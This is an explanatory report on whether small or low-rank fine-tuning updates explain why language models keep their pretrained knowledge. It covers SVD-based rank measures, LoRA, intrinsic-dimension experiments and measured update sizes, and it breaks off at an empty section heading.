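# Small and low-rank fine-tuning updates as an explanation of why pretrained knowledge survives

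## What does it mean to say that old knowledge survives fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network after a longer, more general round of training. For a language model, that first round is called pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and in doing so acquires most of its grammar, facts and general skills. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, such as answered instructions, medical questions or computer code. This usually teaches the model the new task, but it also tends to lower the model's scores on things it could do before. Researchers have studied this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

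When fine-tuning lowers a model's score on old questions, the model often still has most of the knowledge needed to answer them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered about 96% of the other half correctly, even when they did this after the new training had ended. The retraining half did not contain those answers, so the model must have kept them.

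A network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights. One common explanation for why old knowledge survives is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, or only along a few directions, and so leaves most of what pretraining stored intact. People often confuse small changes with changes along a few directions, but a little linear algebra shows why they are different.

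### The weight update and its directions

Most of a network's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers x, which is the network's internal description of the text at some point in the computation, and turns it into another list, Wx. A language model with several billion weights has a couple of hundred such matrices. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Continued pretraining is further training on large amounts of plain text from a new domain, usually billions of tokens. Whatever the training, its total effect on one matrix is the fine-tuned matrix minus the pretrained one:

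ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_pretrained

This difference is the weight update. For a matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns it has 16.8 million entries, far too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore use the singular value decomposition (SVD), a way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds a multiple of one pattern, u, to the output. The number σ sets how strongly. The patterns v and u are called singular vectors, and the strengths σ are called singular values, by convention listed from largest to smallest. The input patterns are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns, so no piece duplicates another. A "direction" of an update is one such piece.

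Two norms describe how big an update is. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths of all its directions. The spectral norm is the strength of the strongest direction, σ₁, which is also the most the update can change the output for an input of length 1. "Small" normally means small relative to the pretrained weights, so researchers divide the update's norm by the norm of those weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, tracks the distance between the current and pretrained parameters as a share of the size of the pretrained ones.

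The rank of an update is the number of directions whose strength is above zero, and it doesn't depend on the update's size. An update with a Frobenius norm of 1 can consist of one direction of strength 1 or 400 directions of strength 0.05 each, since 400 × 0.05² = 1. Shrinking the single direction to a hundredth of its strength makes the update a hundred times smaller but leaves its rank at 1.

| Update | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Rank | Directions holding 90% of the energy | Stable rank |
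|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction of strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 directions of strength 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| One direction of strength 0.8 and 399 of about 0.03 | 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 290 | 1.6 |
| One direction of strength 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are there because plain rank is nearly useless on real updates. Full fine-tuning nudges practically every direction at least a little, so the strict count comes out at or near the maximum. Researchers report an effective rank instead, meaning the number of directions that carry most of the strength, and there are several ways to compute one. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares five:

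- a threshold count, which includes every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest;
- the energy rank, the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the energy (the sum of squared strengths);
- an entropy measure, which is high when the strengths are evenly spread;
- the participation ratio, which also rewards evenness but gives strong directions more weight;
- the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm.

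All five ignore overall size. Multiply an update by a thousand and none of them moves.

These measures can give very different results for the same matrix. In the table's third row, which is an invented example, the stable rank is below 2, but it takes 290 directions to reach 90% of the energy. Real updates have a somewhat similar shape, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. When Altaf fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on instructions, the update had 97% of the maximum possible rank by the threshold count but just under 10% by stable rank. A statement that fine-tuning is "low-rank" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

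An update's size and effective rank are related when the strength of its directions is capped. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) proves that if no direction of an update is stronger than a cap δ, the update's effective rank (by the entropy measure) is at least its squared Frobenius norm divided by δ². For example, an update with a Frobenius norm of 1 and a cap of 0.05 has an effective rank of at least 400. So a large update with no strong direction must be spread across many directions. The theorem doesn't limit how large such an update can be.

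### An update that is low-rank by design

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a fine-tuning method that fixes the maximum rank in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it to make fine-tuning cheaper, on the hypothesis that the changes a model needs for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank" anyway. The method leaves the pretrained matrix W untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. The model then computes with

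W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the chosen rank and α is a constant that scales the update. If W is 4096 × 4096, then B is 4096 × r and A is r × 4096. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

A LoRA update is low-rank by construction, but it can still be large. At rank 16, for example, the rank limit doesn't restrict how strong training makes each of the sixteen directions. The update's size depends on the learning rate, α and how long training runs. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, observed that the singular values of LoRA updates grew during training while accuracy on the original pretraining task fell.

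LoRA also makes one sense of "survival" trivial. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the update BA from the fine-tuned weights recovers the pretrained weights exactly, which amounts to having kept a copy of the old model. It is harder to say how much of the old knowledge remains in the sum W + BA, which the fine-tuned model runs on, and what it would take to retrieve it.

### Forgetting, recovery and overwriting

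Here, forgetting means a measured drop in performance on old tasks or old data after fine-tuning, whatever the cause. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define it a little differently in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They count any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which would include harmless changes.

Researchers usually measure the drop with benchmarks or with the loss on text. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which test picking the likely continuation of an everyday scene, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and answering grade-school science questions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) also measured the loss on a sample of pretraining text, which rises when the model gives less probability to the words that actually occur. Perplexity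 is the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better. The related KL divergence compares the model's output probabilities with the original model's instead of with the text. Loss on text picks up small changes across everything the model once learned. Benchmarks are coarser but closer to what users notice. Neither shows whether the model has lost knowledge or only stopped using it. For example, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), recall of old facts collapsed and then partly came back while the model went on training on new facts alone.

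Knowledge is recoverable if restoring it takes far less training or information than learning it anew, and overwritten if restoring it takes about as much. Testing for this requires a second model that never had the knowledge, because quick relearning might only mean that the material is easy. The idea predates computing. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and the time saved, or "savings", became a way to measure memory that recall tests miss.

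The comparison model must be chosen carefully. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, gave the comparison model the same names, possible answers and sentence patterns, and withheld only the link between a name and its answer. A model that had once learned the link needed about 18% fewer updates to restore it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found that speech recognition models that switched languages early in training relearned their lost first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. Savings of this size show that traces remain, but they fall well short of "far less training". Most cases will probably lie between full recovery and overwriting, and a study that reports only that some advantage remained has not shown that the knowledge is intact.

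Relearning speed can also make knowledge look overwritten when it is still present. Luo and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules, and then retrained them on the full grammar. A new network learned the simplest rules within a few steps. The fine-tuned network took longer because retraining first had to undo a strong tendency to avoid those rules. This happened even at stages when a simple classifier could still extract the relevant information from the network's internal states.

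Experimenters can avoid retraining altogether by removing or weakening part of ΔW and checking whether the old ability returns. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update, and Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by weakening individual strong directions in LoRA-trained models. Since the edit involves no training on the old material, whatever returns must have been in the weights already. But the edit has to use little information from the old weights, because subtracting all of ΔW would restore every old ability whether or not it had survived fine-tuning.

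### The explanation as a chain of claims

With these terms the explanation comes apart into four claims:

1. Fine-tuning produces an update that is small, or low-rank, or both.
2. An update of that kind disturbs the model's old computations very little.
3. The stored knowledge therefore remains in the weights, even where the model no longer shows it.
4. Because it remains, a little retraining or a simple edit brings it back.

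Researchers can measure whether a fine-tuning update is low-rank, and the answer may depend on the kind of training. Hu and colleagues drew on fairly modest adaptation tasks when they hypothesized that updates have low intrinsic rank. Biderman and colleagues studied full fine-tuning on billions of tokens of code and found updates with an effective rank 10 to 100 times the rank typically used in LoRA.

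The explanation depends mostly on inferring from the update's small size and low rank that the old computations survive. The two properties support this inference for different reasons. If an update is weak even in its strongest direction, it can't change the matrix's output much for any input. A low-rank update responds to only a few input patterns, so it leaves the output unchanged for inputs that contain none of them, but it may change the output greatly for inputs that contain them. Both arguments have gaps, because small changes in one layer can grow in the next, and the few patterns that a low-rank update responds to may be ones that the old knowledge relies on. Altaf found that random noise of the same total size as a real update could cut a model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%. Modest size therefore isn't enough to protect a model, and something about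 the direction of real updates must matter as well.

The claim that fine-tuning hardly disturbs the old computations also seems at odds with the 90-point fall in accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. To reconcile the two, the explanation needs some way for a change to alter behaviour drastically but storage only slightly. Zheng and colleagues propose that the model loses "task alignment", its ability to apply stored knowledge to a given kind of question. Palit and colleagues describe a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts together, hiding them but leaving their positions relative to one another mostly unchanged. On that account the shift itself can be large, so knowledge could survive for reasons that have little to do with the size or rank of the update. A successful recovery therefore does not by itself confirm the earlier claims in the chain.

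Less forgetting and easier recovery are also different outcomes. Suppose one fine-tuned model loses 5 points on an old test and needs as much training to regain them as it first took to gain them. Another loses 80 points but regains them in a few dozen steps. The second model's score drops further, but it has kept more of the knowledge it seems to have lost. The common finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning concerns the size of the drop. Testing whether the lost performance is also easier to recover after LoRA requires a recovery experiment on both kinds of model.

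## How few adjustable directions does fine-tuning need?

The first claim in the chain, that fine-tuning updates are small or low-rank, grew out of an experiment that measures how many numbers must be adjustable for training to succeed. The experiment does not measure the size or rank of the updates. For some language tasks, a few hundred adjustable numbers are enough in models with hundreds of millions of weights.

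### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method with a toy problem. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten requirements, you can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The problem's intrinsic dimension is 10, the number of requirements.

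Nobody can list the requirements on a real network in this way, so Li and colleagues estimate their number by experiment:

1. Freeze all D weights of the network at their starting values, θ₀.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and freeze that too.
3. Train only a short list z of d numbers, starting from zero, and set the weights to θ = θ₀ + Pz.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance it gets from ordinary training.

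Each column of P is a fixed random pattern of change across all the weights, and training adjusts only how much of each pattern to add. The measured intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of full performance. Li and colleagues chose 90% because matching full performance sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as there were weights, and the result varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy. The measured value is an upper bound, since a run with a smaller d may have failed only because training missed a solution that existed.

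In the toy problem, solutions appeared at d = 10, as expected. A network with 199,210 weights that recognised handwritten digits needed about 750 dimensions, or 0.4% of its weights. The researchers also shuffled the labels, so that a network had to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers. A larger network needed about 190,000 dimensions to reach 90% accuracy on those training examples. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore a property of some tasks, not of neural networks in general.

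### A few hundred numbers for a language model

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the experiment to language models, using the pretrained weights as θ₀. They wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights. They worked mainly with BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that developers commonly fine-tuned to classify text. Their two main tasks, MRPC and QQP, both involve classifying whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 labeled pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 labeled pairs of questions.

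Storing P was the practical obstacle. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, a full random matrix with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues replaced it with the Fastfood transform, which has a similar effect without the storage. It flips the signs of the numbers at random, mixes them using a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, shuffles them, rescales them at random and mixes them again. They also tried a version with one trainable scale per layer, counted within d, so that training could put more of the change into the layers where it helped most:

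θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

Here i is the layer and λᵢ is its scale. With this version, RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark on MRPC with 207 trainable numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte at 32 bits each, and on QQP with 774. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP.

Intrinsic dimension also fell as pretraining went on. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept dropping, although pretraining never used data from those tasks. Among published models, larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions for MRPC, but this comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in their pretraining.

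These results support part of the explanation for why pretrained knowledge survives. A few hundred numbers are too few to hold a working paraphrase detector, so the fine-tuned model must still be using a great deal of what pretraining stored. But this applies only to knowledge that helps with the new task. A model could keep everything useful for comparing sentences and still lose its knowledge of chemistry.

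Aghajanyan and colleagues also used intrinsic dimension to bound how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples. If m is the number of training examples, then with high probability

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

The O leaves out a constant factor. For MRPC with d = 207, the square root is about 0.24. Replacing d with all 355 million weights gives about 310, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound applies only to models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged that no one had shown that ordinary training works within such a space, though they thought experiments suggested that it does.

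### From few numbers to low rank

Hu and colleagues drew their intrinsic-rank hypothesis from these two papers, reasoning that if a pretrained model can learn a task within a small random subspace, its weight update may also have low rank. They tested this on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by training LoRA updates for two matrices in each layer, where the largest possible rank was 12,288. Accuracy on turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. They didn't expect such a low rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of fine-tuning on a language other than the one used in pretraining.

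The LoRA experiment shows directly that a low-rank update was enough for those tasks. The random-subspace experiments don't show this, because an update with few trainable numbers can still have high rank. If d is 1, training adjusts a single number, and the update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix is that number times a fixed table of random values. Such a table almost certainly has full rank, 4,096. Its effective rank is high too, since the stable rank is about a quarter of the width, or 1,024, for values drawn independently from a normal distribution. By contrast, a rank-1 LoRA update to the same matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, and GPT-3's rank-1 updates had 4.7 million in total.

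Some later methods exploit this difference on purpose. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, describe one called VeRA, which freezes two random thin matrices and trains only lists of scaling factors for them. This allows a much higher rank than LoRA for a similar number of trainable values, as the arithmetic for one 4096 × 4096 matrix shows:

| What training adjusts | Trainable numbers | Highest possible rank of the update |
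|---|---|---|
| The strength of one random pattern | 1 | 4,096 |
| LoRA at rank 1 | 8,192 | 1 |
| VeRA at rank 1,024 | 5,120 | 1,024 |

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a small update either. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) uses an example in which the weights only have to sum to 1. Almost any random direction contains a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But suppose there are a million weights, all starting at zero. The nearest solution raises each weight by a millionth, a total distance of 0.001. Along a random direction, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the typical distance to a solution is about 1.5, more than a thousand times as far. In real networks, some error is acceptable and the solutions form curved regions, so the factor will be different. Still, restricting training to random directions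 is more likely to increase the distance than to reduce it.

### Recent models and very small updates

Later experiments have needed far fewer trainable numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

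Their method, TinyLoRA, restricts the update to a few of the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, keeping only the top r directions, and each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. The main experiments used r = 2, so these updates have low rank as well as few trainable numbers.

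Supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate written solutions, did much worse at this scale, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a written solution contains a lot of wording that is irrelevant to getting the answer right, and supervised training trains the model to reproduce all of it. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. If this explanation is correct, the number of dimensions needed depends on the training method as well as the task.

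On harder mathematics, the result depended heavily on the starting model. The table shows average accuracy (%) over six benchmarks after reinforcement learning, for the same model and a sister model specialised in mathematics.

| Trainable numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not tested |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
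| 6,272 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 55.2 | 59.5 |

By the 90% rule, the first model needs at most 13 trainable numbers and the second needs more than 6,272. The rule also becomes misleading when a model is already good at the task. In this second set of tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Ninety per cent of 91.7 is 82.5, which the model exceeded before fine-tuning, so its intrinsic dimension would be zero. A fairer measure is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that the small update captures. With 196 trainable numbers, that share is 87% for the first model and 29% for the second.

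Before any training, the two baselines for GSM8K also differ by 12 points, 76% in one set-up and 88.2% in the other. This gap is most of the 15 points gained by training 13 numbers, and it fits one explanation from Morris and colleagues, that the knowledge was already in the model and training only changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also urge caution because Llama models, from a different developer, barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and all of the tests were mathematical.

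There is now some evidence from outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed updates to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed versions kept 84–97% of the accuracy of a standard LoRA model. They were small enough for the kind of bound that Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed to guarantee an accuracy 6–11% below what the models reached. Ordinary LoRA updates, even at rank 1, were too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

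The number of adjustable directions fine-tuning needs can change by a factor of thousands depending on how the task is presented. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained the open model Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K problems with the solutions written in 14 different ways. They looked for the smallest LoRA update that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems. It took about 1.5 million trainable numbers when the solutions were short computer programs, and about 5.2 billion when the model had to give the answer with no working. Brief worked solutions took 3.9 million, but 2.7 billion when half of them were wrong. LoRA needs more trainable numbers than a random subspace does, so the absolute values are too high, but the model and the problems were the same throughout the comparison.

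The results for shuffled digits and wrong solutions both suggest that adjusting a handful of numbers is enough when training draws on something the model can nearly do already, but that many more are needed when the material has no pattern the model can use. New facts often lack such a pattern. For example, nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday. The low counts therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to fine-tuning that teaches large numbers of facts.

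### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

Araya and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. This definition concerns only where solutions are, so it doesn't describe the route training takes when every weight is free to move. Li and colleagues found that the choice of random subspace made little difference, so there are a great many different solutions, and full fine-tuning may end at one outside all of these subspaces.

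Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, likewise separate whether a subspace contains a good solution from whether training can reach it. For a simplified, bowl-shaped loss, they predict the required dimension from how steeply the loss rises in each direction and how the line from the starting point to the solution is oriented relative to the steep directions. Few dimensions are enough when the loss is nearly flat in most directions. This flatness makes a small subspace sufficient, but it also allows full fine-tuning to drift in the flat directions, because drifting there barely raises the loss on the new task.

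In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a good small update existed, but direct training was slower to find it. They first trained an ordinary LoRA model by reinforcement learning, then trained the much smaller update to imitate it. When they instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the small update, on mathematics, the rewards were about 10% lower for the same number of steps.

Ordinary training may use few directions even when nothing restricts it to them. In Li and colleagues' toy problem it uses exactly ten, because each requirement pushes the weights along one fixed direction. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes how low-rank structure emerges during the training of deep linear networks, which are simplified networks that only multiply by one matrix after another. In a language model, however, the pushes change as the weights change,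 and different examples push in different directions. Whether real updates are low-rank therefore has to be measured. Biderman and colleagues found high effective ranks after long training on code, which is evidence against a general rule that updates are low-rank.

The larger gap is that none of these studies measured how much the models forgot about old tasks. Li and colleagues started from random weights, so their networks had no earlier knowledge to lose. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested each model on the task they had just taught it, and Morris and colleagues tested theirs only on mathematics.

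The number of dimensions in an update also does not determine whether pretrained knowledge survives. A fixed pattern of random noise, scaled by a single adjustable number, is a one-dimensional update. Altaf's noise experiment showed that such an update can do severe damage even when it is no larger than a real fine-tuning update.

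## How much do the weights change, and in how many directions?

To measure a weight update directly, researchers need copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. Developers of open models often publish both, so outsiders can measure the updates too.

### How far fine-tuned weights move

Some of the early measurements come from BERT. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned a version with 109 million weights on eight language-understanding tasks, in runs of between 234 and 36,816 steps. They compared the model's attention matrices, which control how it combines information from different words, with the pretrained ones. The L1 distance, which is based on the absolute changes to individual weights, was between 0.1 and 3.3, compared with about 41 between the pretrained matrices and a fresh random initialisation. The angle between the old and new weights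 was at most about 5 degrees, while unrelated matrices are at right angles. The shortest run moved the weights least and the longest moved them most.

The tasks can also be solved with weights far from the pretrained ones. In another experiment, Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained only a new output layer and the choice of which pretrained weights to set to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. The model could learn the tasks with up to 40% of its weights at zero and little loss of performance, and most of these solutions were far from the pretrained weights by L1 distance. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at a nearby solution, probably because it takes relatively few small steps.

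More recent models show a similar pattern, with a lot of variation. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight pretrained models with their developers' instruction-following versions. The table shows the Frobenius norm of each update as a share of the pretrained weights' norm, averaged over the model's layers.

| Model | Size of the update relative to the pretrained weights |
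|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% |

These updates are small but reach almost every part of the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the 339 weight arrays were unchanged, and both were short lists of constants. Some models' weights move 26 times as far as others', and the reason is less clear. The smallest Qwen model moved three to four times as far as the larger ones, but the Llama results suggest that the training recipe matters too. Models that moved further tended to gain more on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (a correlation of 0.82). Wang warns against reading much into eight models that differ in architecture, data and training.

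An update with a small Frobenius norm could in principle still be concentrated in one strong direction, so the spectral norm, which measures the strongest direction, is also useful. It equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. In the small models that Altaf fine-tuned on instructions, the update had a lower stable rank than the pretrained weights, so its size relative to those weights was larger by spectral norm than by Frobenius norm. Altaf's averages imply a factor of about 1.4 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.4 for SmolLM2-360M. At those ratios, an update of 4.5% by Frobenius norm would be roughly 6% or 11% by spectral norm.

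Long continued pretraining has changed some models' weights too much for small updates to explain why their knowledge survives. Wang also measured four models that developers made by training Qwen2.5 further on large amounts of code or mathematics. The average relative change was 83% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and between 31% and 47% for the other three. Those lower figures may understate the change, because Wang's average counts short lists of scaling factors as much as matrices with millions of entries. Altaf compared the large matrices of three such specialist models with the originals and found cosine similarities between 0.20 and 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two matrices with a cosine similarity of 0.60 must differ by at least 80% of the norm of either one.

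Distance between weights is also an imperfect guide to how much the model's computation has changed. Wang shuffled the order of the internal units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and adjusted the matrices on either side to match. The layer computed the same outputs, up to rounding error, but its cosine similarity to the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Altaf's random noise, in contrast, did severe damage though it was only the size of an ordinary update.

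### How many directions full fine-tuning uses

In the best-known measurement of rank, Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Python code. At eight points between 0.25 billion and 20 billion tokens, they computed the energy rank of the weight updates, which is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of an update's energy.

Even at the first checkpoint, the updates had an energy rank 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks. If LoRA uses rank 16, that means 160 to 1,600 directions. The rank rose during training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

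The pretrained and fine-tuned matrices had almost the same singular values. In one 4096 × 4096 attention matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined, about 2,000 directions captured 90% of the energy both before and after fine-tuning. The update's singular values were smaller but followed a similar curve, and capturing 90% of its energy took more than 1,500 directions.

Others have since found that the singular values are similarly stable in other kinds of fine-tuning. *GRRR* (2026) reports this for 29 transitions between training stages, covering both supervised training and reinforcement learning. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), the singular values of the attention matrices changed by no more than 0.005 in either kind of training.

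The small change in singular values is only weak evidence that the old computations survive. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W can't move any singular value of W by more than the spectral norm of ΔW, so a small update guarantees small changes, whatever it does to the model. Singular values also don't show which input patterns lead to which outputs. Randomly shuffling the rows of W leaves every singular value unchanged but sends outputs to the wrong places. Biderman and colleagues pointed out that adding weak random noise to a matrix changes its singular values in much the same way as fine-tuning, and concluded that the fine-tuned spectra were not extraordinary.

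The energy rank of the update should also be compared with that of noise. A large square matrix of independent random numbers needs about 51% of its directions to hold 90% of its energy, or roughly 2,090 directions for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. By this measure, the update that Biderman and colleagues examined was not far from noise, but neither were the pretrained weights, which are not random.

Biderman and colleagues analysed only continued pretraining in this way, and noted that instruction tuning might produce updates of lower rank. Altaf's experiments included instruction tuning, though on much smaller models. In separate runs with the same number of training tokens, Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with scrambled word order. The table gives both rank measures as a percentage of the highest possible value.

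| Matrix | Energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 54% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 53% | 9% | 4.0% |
| Update from code | 54% | 9% | 3.8% |
| Update from scrambled text | 44% | 4% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 72% | 44% | 0.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 59% | 18% | 2.2% |

(Noise has an energy rank of 72% here, not 51%, because many of the matrices are far from square.)

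Instruction tuning did not produce a lower-rank update than training on plain text or code. By energy rank, all three updates used over half of the available directions. Their stable rank was far below that of noise, and it was lower still in SmolLM2-360M, at 2.5% of the maximum for instruction tuning. In a matrix with 1,000 possible directions, that would be a stable rank of 25, well within the range of ordinary LoRA ranks. But the strongest 25 directions would not come close to reproducing the update, since it took 44% of the directions in the same model to reach 90% of the energy.

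The stable rank also rose in both models when Altaf trained on about two and a half times as much code, just as the rank rose with more training for Biderman and colleagues. Altaf found the same combination of a few strong directions and a long tail in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights.

### A useful direction inside a high-rank update

Biderman and colleagues noted that doing the new task may take fewer directions than reconstructing the matrix, so a high energy rank does not mean that the model needs all those directions.

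Suppose the useful part of an update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix is a single direction of strength 1. Training also adds a random change to every entry, with a typical size of 0.001. The strongest direction in this noise has a strength of about 0.13, so the useful direction is nearly eight times stronger. But the noise is spread over 16.8 million entries, which together hold 94% of the update's energy. Capturing 90% of the energy therefore takes about 2,050 directions, even though only one of them helps with the task. For an input that matches the useful direction, the useful part changes the output by 1, while the noise changes it by about 0.06.

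Some real updates do look like this. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) treat an update as a low-rank signal plus noise. In one matrix of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, they found 30 singular values that were clearly larger than the other 3,042, which resembled noise. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), most of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning was in the strongest direction of each weight update, although that direction did not hold most of the update's energy and the effective rank of the whole update remained substantial.

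A strong direction isn't always useful. The most concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments came from scrambled text, which has no word order to learn. Altaf also found a published pair of OLMo 2 models, supposedly a base model and its fine-tuned version, whose weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so they did not share a starting point. Yet the difference between them had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, almost the same as for a genuine fine-tuning update. Because the shape of the spectrum doesn't show what a strong direction does, researchers have to test it, for example by removing everything else from the update and running the model.

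The long tail may affect old knowledge even if it contributes nothing to the new task. Fine-tuning optimizes only for the new task, so nothing in the training directly prevents the tail from disturbing other abilities. Even when the useful part of an update is low-rank, the full update is still a high-rank change to the weights that the old knowledge depends on.

### Sparse updates and number precision

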